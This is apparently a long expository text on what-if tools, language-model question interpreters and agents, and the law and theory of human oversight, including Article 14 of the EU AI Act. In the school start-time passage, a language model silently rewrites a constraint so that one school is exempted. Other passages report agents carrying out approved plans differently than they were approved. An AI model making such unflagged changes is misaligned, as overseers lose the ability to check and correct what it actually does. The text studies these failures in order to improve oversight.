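Controllers may accept more advice if it matches their own way of solving conflicts. Some prefer to turn one aircraft behind the other, and some prefer a change of altitude. A program that has learned a controller's habits can propose what she would have done herself. She can check such advice quickly because she knows what to look for, and she is less likely to reject a sound solution just because it is unfamiliar.

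Advice matched to a controller's usual choices will also repeat her mistakes. Suppose her usual turn works well in 90 conflicts out of 100, but in the other ten it takes the aircraft too close to a third one. If the program proposes that turn every time and she always accepts it, acceptance is 100% and she makes the same ten mistakes she would have made alone. She may even feel surer of those decisions because the program proposed the same turn.

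Matched advice also deprives the controller of the second plan that helped people in the routing experiment recognise a mediocre solver. In the ten bad conflicts, she would be better off seeing a climb that she hadn't thought of, even if she rejected more of the program's advice overall. Transparency might also help if the display showed how close her usual turn would come to the third aircraft. To test this, an experiment would have to include conflicts in which the controller's usual solution is poor and count how often she rejects it when the program proposes it.

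## Tests with language models as question interpreters and as planners

Pilots and air traffic controllers ask the software what-if questions by drawing or changing a route on a display. A language model lets people type the question in ordinary words. In some tools, the language model only translates the question into a change to the planning model, and a solver computes the answer. In others, the language model writes the plan itself and may also carry it out, for example by booking a flight or paying a bill. Developers call a language model that acts this way an agent.

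### From a typed question to a new constraint

Microsoft's OptiGuide was an early translator of this kind. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, explain it with a company that buys coffee beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two sites and ships the coffee to three shops. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2. OptiGuide then works through these steps:

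1. It sends the question to the language model, together with sample questions and the code that answers them.
2. The language model writes a line of code that sets the quantity shipped from supplier 1 to roastery 2 to zero.
3. A safeguard checks that the code is valid, and asks for a new version if it isn't.
4. The solver solves the problem again with the new constraint.
5. The language model turns the solver's output into a written answer, which the user sees with the new plan and its cost.

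Microsoft used OptiGuide for planning the delivery of servers to its data centres. Before that, answering a single what-if question could take more than three operators and an engineer.

To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues wrote question templates for five planning problems, filled in different names and had a language model reword the results. This gave groups of closely related questions, usually 10 to 30 per group. The model being tested passed a group only if it answered every test question in it correctly. In 2023, GPT-4 passed 93% of the groups when given ten examples from the same group. It passed at most 84% with ten examples from other groups, and 59% with no examples.

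The 84% figure is the better estimate of accuracy on questions that nobody foresaw. The scoring was strict, since one mistake failed a whole group, but the questions came from templates, so each had one clear meaning. A real planner might ask whether a delivery can arrive "fifteen days earlier", and Li and colleagues point out that this could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. The program in Fouilhé's experiment interpreted 91 of 100 questions correctly.

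Later tools keep the same division of work. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) includes broader questions, such as where to make products for the United States under new tariffs, but the code is still a small change to the original mathematical model. *ORPilot* (2026) proposes storing the mathematical model in a fixed format, so the software can solve the problem again without calling the language model if only a figure in the data changes. A new rule, such as a 40% limit on any one supplier's share, would still require an edit to the mathematical model.

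### A wrong constraint behind a fluent answer

OptiGuide's safeguard checks whether code runs, but not whether it expresses what the user meant. Li and colleagues saw code that ran without errors but was completely wrong. When this happens, the solver correctly answers a question the user didn't ask, and the language model explains that answer well.

The depot in the earlier example sends 10 tonnes of goods at £50 a tonne by road or £30 by rail. The train has room for 6 tonnes, so the best plan costs £380. The manager asks, "What if the train's capacity falls by 2 tonnes?" The language model misreads "by 2" as "to 2" and writes y ≤ 2 instead of y ≤ 4. The solver sends 2 tonnes by rail and 8 by road. The manager reads that more of her goods would have to go by road and that the cost would rise by £80 to £460.

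With 4 tonnes by rail and 6 by road, the cost would be £420, an increase of only £40. If the railway offers to keep the full capacity for £60, she will accept and lose £20. Nothing in this answer looks odd, and the test for solver error doesn't help her, because a tighter constraint should raise the cost, and it did.

She would catch the mistake if the software showed her the formal change before the result:

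*Train capacity: 6 tonnes → 2 tonnes. Nothing else changes.*

She knows she said "by 2" and can stop the calculation. She might not look so closely after reading a plausible answer. The software should also generate this line from the changed planning model itself, because a summary written by the language model could read "capacity reduced by 2 tonnes" while the solver worked with a limit of 2.

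Omissions are harder to catch this way. If she had also asked about a higher road price and the language model had left that out, the screen would have shown one correct line, and she would have had to notice that another was missing.

### How often the translation goes wrong

In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested language models and found many errors, including confusing "change by" with "set to". They collected 405 what-if questions about data such as bank customers and advertising budgets. They gave GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 150 questions each and had them write a complete interactive screen for every question, with sliders, a chart and a prediction.

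GPT-5's screens failed to work in 21% of cases, Claude's in 17% and GPT-4o's in 45%. Users can at least see when a screen is broken. Between 36% and 82% of the working screens, depending on the model, contained an error in some part of the question, and the objective and the constraints were among the least accurate parts.

One question was how much two kinds of advertising would have to grow to push sales past $950,000 in weeks with few adverts of a third kind. GPT-5's screen showed this as impossible, with a highest prediction of $933,027. Its code had tried only a coarse grid of increases and trained the prediction model on the wrong set of weeks. Software that searched properly and used the right weeks predicted $1,253,612. Sales might not rise that far, since the prediction model could be wrong, but a user of GPT-5's screen would have given up because of a poor search.

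Gathani and colleagues then had language models write a short specification, from which a fixed program builds the screen. The specification names the data to use, the outcome, the change, the constraints and the objective. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 1,215 specifications, of which 52% were correct. Of the 578 wrong ones, 520 would still have produced a working screen. So a language model can still misread the question when it writes a specification, but someone can find the misreading there. Instructions aimed at each type of error raised the share of correct specifications to 80%.

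That improvement depends on someone finding the errors. Language models' judgments of whether a specification contained an error matched those of human annotators only 64% of the time. Different models also tended to make the same mistake on the same question, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. The people who checked the specifications knew the format well, but a depot manager would need something as simple as the line about the train.

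Some questions have no single correct reading. The two coders who wrote down what each question meant initially disagreed on 179 of the 405 (44%). A better language model can't settle these cases by itself, because only the person asking knows what she meant. The tool could show her both readings as formal changes and let her choose.

### Conversations about school start times

In a conversation, people can correct a misreading. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin tested this in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), using a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco. Each of ten schools had to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, timetables. Language models played the 436 principals, parents and officials in the conversations, each with hidden preferences about one school's start time, the crowding at each start time and the disruption to families.

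With GPT-4.1 and a well-designed tool, 17% of the simulated people got the best possible timetable for their preferences after a single exchange, and 65% did after a full conversation. These figures probably overstate how much conversation helps, because each simulated person could check whether a timetable was the best possible for them, which no real person can do.

Drossman and colleagues also compared four designs, each adding something to the one before. The table shows how often a full conversation led to the best timetable:

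| Design | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 31% | 45% |
| Adds a description of the problem and a ready-made model | 50% | not tested |
| Adds a program that turns the solver's output into a timetable | 55% | not tested |
| Replaces free code with fixed tools for changing the model | 65% | 63% |

Free code can go wrong. In one conversation, the language model offered a simulated principal a timetable in which some schools had no start time, to show how tight the problem was. When she agreed, the model rewrote the constraint that every school must have one start time so that it exempted a school called McCoppin. Someone who cares about her own school could easily overlook this change.

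The fixed tools did not allow that change. When the principal asked for a 9:30 start and less disruption, the language model reported that no timetable with her start time could keep the average change below 16 minutes. It then offered to relax the limit or try an 8:40 start. But fixed tools also block sensible changes that their designers didn't foresee.

### A prediction in words and a computed result

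Before Drossman and colleagues added the program that produced the timetable, the language model sometimes misread the solver's output and presented a plausible timetable that the solver had never found. The simulated person then gave feedback on that timetable.

The same can happen whenever a language model itself predicts the consequences of a change. It generates a likely continuation of the conversation, which doesn't guarantee that the figures add up. If the manager asks about the smaller train, the model might output that costs would rise to "around £400". This is close to the true £420, but the manager can't tell whether it came from arithmetic or from similar sentences about freight.

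A solver's or simulator's result can also be wrong about the world, but someone can trace the error to a particular number or rule and correct it. A language model can be just as reliable for a calculation if it calls a solver and reports the figure unchanged.

The plain chatbot with GPT-5 searched for timetables by trying them out, without an optimisation solver. In a district with hundreds of schools, this approach would cover a much smaller share of the possible timetables.

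Many everyday tasks have no planning model. Nobody has a formal description of how a travel website will respond to a search or how a client will reply to an email. The closest thing to a simulator is a test environment, a copy of the website or account where the agent can act without real consequences.

### Reviewing and editing an agent's plan

Current agents still write plans that break the rules, so a person who reviews those plans has real errors to find. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which gives agents whole planning problems to model and solve, DeepSeek-V4-Pro seldom met all the constraints on the hard tasks, and repeating the runs made little difference.

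The 2025 experiment by He and colleagues with six everyday tasks had four groups, depending on whether people could edit the plan and whether they approved each action:

| | Agent alone | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Average plan quality, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Tasks carried out correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Trust in the plan matched its quality | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

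These averages combine opposite effects on different tasks. In a currency exchange, the original plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. The plan for setting an alarm was perfect from the start, and the agent succeeded for 89% to 95% of people who left it alone but only 75% to 82% of those who could edit it.

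Most people did not notice the faults. In the groups that could not edit, between 79% and 97% of people trusted each of the three faulty plans. Some of this trust was reasonable. The plan for paying a credit card bill scored only 3 out of 5, but the agent working alone still paid the bill correctly for 78% of people. He's measure counted trust in that plan as a mistake.

These success rates come from an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but newer models may well show the same difference between the alarm and the currency exchange. As plans improve, more edits will change a plan that was already right, and participants in He's study could not test an edit before the agent acted on it.

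### Going back to an earlier point in a run

AGDebugger shows what follows from an edit. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool, which was built for developers whose agents fail somewhere in a long run. In one of the paper's examples, five agents had to find a baseball statistic from 1977. One planned the work and another browsed the web. After exchanging 71 messages, the agents gave a wrong answer.

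AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message, which lets a developer go back to a message, change it and run the agents again from there. For example, she might tell the browsing agent to sort the table of players before reading it. The new run appears in a separate column next to the old one, so she can see where they diverge. The developer can answer a what-if question about the agents' behavior by rerunning them.

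Eight people with experience of language models each had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer, and two succeeded. The group still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, and said that it helped them understand why the agents failed. In an earlier part of the study, six people described the errors equally well with a version of the tool that could display the messages but not edit them. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading first, which left little time to benefit from editing.

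Going back to an earlier step restores the agents only approximately. AGDebugger reopens the web page at the same place, but it can't restore everything the website has stored or take back an email or a payment. Anyone who wants to explore several versions of an action with lasting effects needs a test environment.

### Separating the effect of a change from chance

An agent can also give different results when nobody has changed anything. The 63 people in He's study who had no control all had the same plan for booking a television repair, and the agent got it right for only 44% of them. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different web page and then a different result.

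Newer models also give different results from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense claim task and 0.10 in another. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had three models, Opus, Sol and Terra, analyse the same financial data several times. Two runs of the same model reached opposite conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model.

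These differences can grow in longer tasks. *ARIA* (2026) repeated tests of car entertainment systems five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tasks of one to three steps always ended the same way, but those with more than seven steps were less stable.

A steady average can hide inconsistent results on individual tests. Over five identical runs in *AgentLens* (2026), the overall score of a model called GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 tests passed in some runs and failed in others. A company choosing between agents may care mostly about the average, but someone about to approve a single payment needs to know whether that payment is right.

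People can easily mistake chance for the effect of a change. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of agents that rank possible rare diseases for 624 patients. The researchers removed agents that act only after the ranking and so could not affect it. The share of patients whose correct disease ranked first still shifted, typically by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Someone who didn't know the order of the agents might have attributed the shift to the removal.

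A developer using AGDebugger faces the same problem, which Epperson and colleagues list as open. Suppose her agent would succeed in 30% of runs restarted from a certain message. She edits the message and the next run succeeds, but this would happen 30% of the time even if the edit had no effect. If she tries five edits that have no effect, the probability that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

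To test an edit, she can go back to the same point and run the agents 20 times with the old message and 20 times with the new one. If 6 runs succeed with the old message and 14 with the new one, the edit probably helped, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time. With five runs each, 1 success against 4 would be unconvincing, because chance would produce a gap that wide about 21% of the time. If she picked the edit because it did best in a first round, she should test it again with fresh runs.

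The scoring can vary as well. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a language model judge the same recorded runs of GPT-5.4 three times, and the success rate had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Checking the outcome directly, for instance by looking at the balance of the test account, is safer where possible.

Travellers who ask an agent for a new plan need the same caution. For example, a traveller might ask for a cheaper hotel and get a plan that also has a different flight. If she asks for the original trip five times and the flight changes each time, the cheaper hotel was not the reason for the new flight.

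### Whether the agent carries out the approved plan

A solver's route plan is a list of stops that a driver can follow exactly, but an agent's plan is usually text. In He's study, the agent read one approved step at a time and only then chose an action and its details, such as dates and amounts, so approving the text did not settle those choices.

The trip to Japan shows that people can be right to trust a plan and still get the wrong trip. Experts gave the plan 5 out of 5, and about 81% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. But the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request when it carried out the plan, and only 6% of the trips were right without human involvement.

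*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured which parts of a run vary, using 19 tasks with ten runs each. The sequence of tools stayed fairly similar from run to run, with an average score of 0.87. The details that the agents filled in, such as search terms and the wording of messages, varied more and scored 0.69. If someone approves the step "email the client about the delay", the wording of the email is therefore likely to vary more between runs than the decision to send it.

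A safer design would ask people to approve the exact actions, including the recipient, the amount and the full text of each message. An ordinary program would then carry out exactly those actions and stop if one was no longer possible. But people would still have to notice mistakes. In He's study, participants who approved actions saw the details of each one before it happened, yet only 22% to 23% of their trips to Japan were right. The software might help by marking where the actions depart from the request, such as by leaving out a visit to Nara.

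Rehearsing in a test environment lets people see a complete run before anything real happens. However, if the agent starts over for the real task, it may act differently. An agent that makes a serious error in one run out of ten has a 90% chance of a clean rehearsal and a 35% chance of ten clean rehearsals in a row. It takes 29 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%.

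Replaying the actions recorded in the rehearsal avoids this source of variation, as long as the real website still matches the test copy. If the flight has since sold out, the program should stop and let the person approve a new one, because an agent that picks a replacement by itself is again carrying out a plan that nobody has seen.

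## Legal and theoretical arguments about human oversight

A dispatcher who approves a route, or a traveller who approves an agent's booking, is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. European law requires this kind of human oversight for some systems, but critics doubt that people can provide it. What-if tools could help by letting a reviewer test a plan before approving it.

### What oversight demands

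To stop a bad plan, a person has to notice that it is bad, understand it well enough to know what to do, and have the time and authority to change or stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight is effective only if the person meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
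- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

A dispatcher lacks causal power if nobody passes her corrections on to the driver. She may lack self-control after approving routes for eleven hours. Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so someone who lacks one of them can't fairly be blamed for a bad plan.

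They list what-if analyses among the technical features that can improve epistemic access, so a what-if tool helps mainly with one of the four conditions. A dispatcher who can explore fifty routes but change none provides no oversight.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides noticing a problem into three steps: the relevant information has to be available, and the person has to detect it and interpret it correctly. If the map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, the information is missing. If the closure is on line 60 of a list of warnings, the information is available but the person may not detect it.

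Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested parts of these accounts in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble. The software offered participants six, four, two or only one action, and they had up to seven seconds to choose. In the last video, every action led to a crash. People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they knew less and had less influence on the outcome. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference.

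Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people rarely did. The article's counts for the four groups add up to 50 rejections in 2,800 decisions, while its discussion gives a total of 44.

The result fits the idea that responsibility requires a real choice. But Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, and someone can feel responsible without being able to prevent harm. A display with four routes that all cross the closed bridge might make a dispatcher feel in charge, even though she can't use any of them. In the first nine videos, the software never removed the correct action, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice if it did.

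Other recent work comes less close to testing the four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that ideas from design workshops agree with those conditions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied oversight in people's everyday jobs for three months, including how much control they had over how and when they worked. It notes that most earlier research proposed requirements without testing them. A direct test would vary one condition at a time. For example, researchers could give one group of dispatchers the authority to change routes, allow another group only to comment, and count the poor plans that each group let through.

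### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee systems that the Act classes as high-risk while those systems are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026.

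The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The provider, which develops the system, can build them in or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must enable the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
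- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

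The Article requires awareness of automation bias but does not require people to avoid it. A dispatcher may know that she tends to trust the computer and still accept a poor route because she has no way to test it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The Article addresses what the provider builds, but the deployer decides how many plans a person has to review in an hour. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

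Article 14 does not require what-if tools. It mentions "human-machine interface tools" and "interpretation tools", and a what-if tool could count as either. But a provider could argue that a clear display, a good explanation and an override button are enough. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effectively" means in particular cases. They also criticise the list for covering the system's output but not its input. This is a serious gap for a planning system, because many model errors come from bad input, such as an old map.

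The requirements don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment published on 24 July 2026 took effect three days later and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a German law firm's guide, gives the new dates for the part of the Act that includes Article 14 and the deployers' duties:

| High-risk system | Examples | New date |
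|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | Employment, credit assessment, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Systems in products covered by Annex I | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Some tools for power grids or medical treatment could therefore fall under Article 14. A program that only shortens delivery routes probably would not.

Checking compliance will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button or that staff were trained, but neither proves that anyone would catch a mistake. An experiment can measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to other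 workplaces. A what-if function could easily become another checklist item, and a company could then pass even if its dispatchers never use it.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidance. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look safe. People accept wrong advice from algorithms, reject good advice, and continue to rely too much on automation even after training and instructions to check it.

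One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the score as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, judges have to use their discretion to correct its errors, and he finds little evidence that they can.

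He also argues that oversight policies shift blame to the people with the least power. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work. But police leadership had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

A what-if tool could make this problem worse. A company that knows its planning model is out of date could defend itself by pointing out that the dispatcher was free to test alternatives. Green says that even good human oversight could have this effect, because it makes an unjust system harder to challenge.

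However, he also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the program's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the overall evidence as mixed and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has clarified what it requires.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions about people. A judge can't check on the day of the hearing whether a defendant will reoffend, but a dispatcher can check at once whether a 92 km route meets the same constraints as a 100 km one. Green's argument is therefore weaker for solver errors. It still largely applies to model errors and objective mismatches, where the reviewer needs information or authority that the software doesn't give her.

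Green accepts a role for people in decisions, but he proposes that government agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval before using it. Researchers would test the oversight in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards. If an algorithm ignores something that matters, he wants the agency to change or abandon it. By the same reasoning, if dispatchers move the same customer to the morning every day, the company should add a morning constraint for that customer to the planning model rather than count the daily corrections as evidence that oversight works.

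### The case for exploration, premise by premise

The argument that exploration makes oversight effective has four premises:

1. The reviewer asks questions that are relevant to the fault.
2. The answers reveal the fault.
3. She interprets the answers correctly.
4. Her organisation lets her act on them.

If all four premises hold, she can change or stop the faulty plan. Suppose each premise holds for 80% of the faulty plans that meet the earlier ones. She then catches 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of all faulty plans. Software that always revealed the fault would raise this only to 0.8³, or about 51%. If the organisation let her act in just 30% of cases, she would catch only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 19%, even with that software.

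#### Relevant questions

A reviewer can find a solver error without knowing what is wrong, since even random questions exposed some poor plans in Krarup's tests. To find an objective mismatch, she has to ask about something that matters to her or the organisation. To find a model error, she has to ask a question that involves the part of the model that is wrong.

What-if questions can expose errors in a planner's model because people often know things that they don't think of until something prompts them. Suppose the model wrongly treats an open bridge as closed. A dispatcher might look at the proposed route without noticing that it avoids the bridge. If she asks for a route across it and the software replies that none exists, she has a reason to suspect the map. This is the best reply to a critic, who could say that such questions are pointless because a dispatcher who knows that a bridge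 is closed doesn't need to ask, and one who doesn't know has no reason to. The questions work only for facts she already knows, so they don't help with a closure she hasn't heard about.

#### Answers that reveal the fault

Finding a cheaper plan that meets the same constraints proves that the solver made an error, but a weak solver may miss such a plan. A lower bound on the cost or a second, independent solver can reduce this risk.

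An answer to a what-if question can reveal an objective mismatch only if the reviewer can see what the objective leaves out. If the screen shows only distance, a route can look excellent even though it gets the driver home at nine in the evening. Showing the full timetable would help, even if nobody has decided how much a late finish should count against a route.

This premise is weakest when the model itself is wrong, because alternatives from the same model repeat its mistakes. Supporters of exploration can reply that the tool could include evidence from outside the model, such as drivers' reports, but they would then be conceding that re-solving the model is not enough by itself.

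#### Correct interpretation

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a comparison, as some pilots did when they accepted a faulty route even though they had worked out an alternative. Green describes studies in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A table of cost and delay could similarly draw a dispatcher's attention away from the driver's need for rest.

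Green also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. A supporter of what-if questions can reply that a what-if answer gives the reviewer a second plan to compare, while an explanation often only gives reasons for the first. The routing experiments support this reply for solver error, and the robot routes with alternatives support it for objective mismatch. The pilots' results are evidence against it for model error.

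#### Permission to act

A dispatcher who finds a better route can usually use it, but she may not be allowed to edit the map. If she disagrees with the objective, she may not even be entitled to override it. A company may have good reasons to save fuel even if shifts get longer, and a dispatcher who changes every route would be replacing the company's decision with her own. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the people who correct single outputs from those who can redesign the system, and let the first group pass problems on to the second.

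They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Paperwork can have the same effect. If a dispatcher must fill out a three-minute form for each route they change but none for those they accept, changing ten routes adds half an hour of paperwork. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may not override an output if they expect trouble explaining why in a report.

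Exploring alternatives can make it a little easier to justify rejecting a plan, because "this route is 8 km shorter and meets every constraint" is easy to defend, though a hunch that a storm will grow is much harder to defend. The organisation could also ask for a short reason for accepting some plans, so that accepting is not always the easier choice.

### Evidence for and against the reviewer's own idea

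In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) thinks starting with a recommendation is part of the problem. He compares two imaginary friends, one who always tells you what to do and defends the advice, and another who asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. When he asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose the first.

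Software like the second friend would not necessarily recommend anything. If a dispatcher suggested visiting the northern villages first, the software could reply that this avoids the school traffic but brings the van to one customer before opening time. Miller recommends this approach for important decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploration.

Many what-if tools explain only the drawbacks of the user's alternative. When a parent asks why a plan leaves out cooking, for example, the software lists what would get worse if cooking were included. Miller objects that such contrastive explanations give reasons for the machine's recommendation and against every alternative. To meet his objection, the software would also have to list what the plan with cooking does better.

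Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal in two experiments with lay people recruited online. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. The software measured how strongly each feature x supported a price class h:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20% of other houses. High-priced houses are then three times as likely to be new as other houses, so the weight is log 3, or about 1.1. Because the weight is positive, being new is evidence that a house is high-priced; a negative weight would be evidence against it. If a third of all houses are high-priced, learning that a house is new raises the probability that it is high-priced from 33% to 60%.

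One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three classes, also without a prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the first and was less likely to follow the software when it was wrong, but slightly more likely to go against the software when it was right.

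The results support Miller's proposal, at least when there are only three possible answers. A delivery problem has far too many routes for a person to consider, so a reviewer who has to suggest every option herself may never think of the best one. The last group also relied more on the displayed evidence than on their background knowledge. That is reasonable if the evidence is sound, but a reviewer often needs background knowledge to catch a model error.

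Developers have since applied the idea to medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses for skin cancer images. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

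A person can also form her own view before looking at the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other ways to make people think before they accept an answer. According to Miller's summary, these methods slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly change overall performance. Participants also liked these methods least.

Later results are mixed too. Le and colleagues review studies in which radiologists used the software's advice less if they gave their own answer first, even when the software was more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether people answered before or after seeing the advice, although those who answered first were 65% more likely to revise their answers.

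Whether the method is worth using depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are poor. Deciding first leads staff to stop three more of the poor plans, but also to reject five more of the 90 good ones. If a poor plan costs £500 and rejecting a good one costs £40, the company saves £1,500 − £200 = £1,300. If a poor plan costs only £50, the company loses £200 − £150 = £50, even before paying for the extra time.

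Deciding before seeing the machine's answer can also take much longer for a plan than for a diagnosis. A dispatcher can't draw up a 40-stop route before looking at each proposal, but she could write down what a good route must do today, such as avoid the bridge and reach the hospital before ten. That would record some of her own knowledge before the machine's plan influences her, though researchers would need to test whether it helps. It wouldn't protect her against mistakes she shares with the software, as when some military planners copied Weasel's omission even after making their own lists.

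### What a record of questions can prove

Planning software can easily save every question a reviewer asks. After an accident, the record might show that she tested the route against heavy traffic and had good reason to approve it. It might also show three questions per plan because the company required three. The constructed example below has two reviewers who each checked 40 real plans and, without knowing which they were, 20 test plans:

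| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 180 | 90 |
| Questions taken from suggested buttons | 180 | 25 |
| Typical time between the last answer and the decision | 2 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Poor test plans stopped | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Good test plans accepted | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Reviewer A asked twice as many questions as Reviewer B but almost never stopped a poor plan. The test plans are the best evidence in the table because an auditor knows which of them are poor. If the two reviewers were equally good, the number of poor plans they stopped would differ this much only about 2% of the time. But the sample is small, and B's true rate of stopping poor plans could be from about 35% to 93%.

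The test plans should include all three kinds of fault, since a reviewer who is good at finding shorter routes may still miss a closed bridge. The software must also make sure that nobody carries out a poor test plan. For real plans, an audit should record:

- the plan, the objective and the version of the planning model and its data
- the exact change the software computed for each question, and whether the reviewer or the software suggested the question
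- the answer she saw, including whether the solver finished or ran out of time
- her decision and a short reason, written at the time
- how long she had, how many plans were waiting and what she had the authority to change
- any fault she reported, and what the organisation did about it

The reason has to date from the time of the decision because, as Langer and colleagues warn, a company could justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible. An auditor should also be careful with a record with no questions. An experienced dispatcher may see at a glance that a plan is good, and a rule that punished her for asking nothing would only produce more records like A's.

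Responsibility also depends on who could have prevented the harm. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees what and tried it on a hiring process. They found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The same problem could arise between a company's dispatcher and the team that maintains its map.

Suppose a dispatcher reports on Monday that a bridge is closed, the map team doesn't update the map, and on Thursday a colleague approves a route across the bridge. If the record contained only the approval, the colleague would be blamed. A fuller record would show that the map team had known about the closure for three days, and whether anyone had told the colleague.
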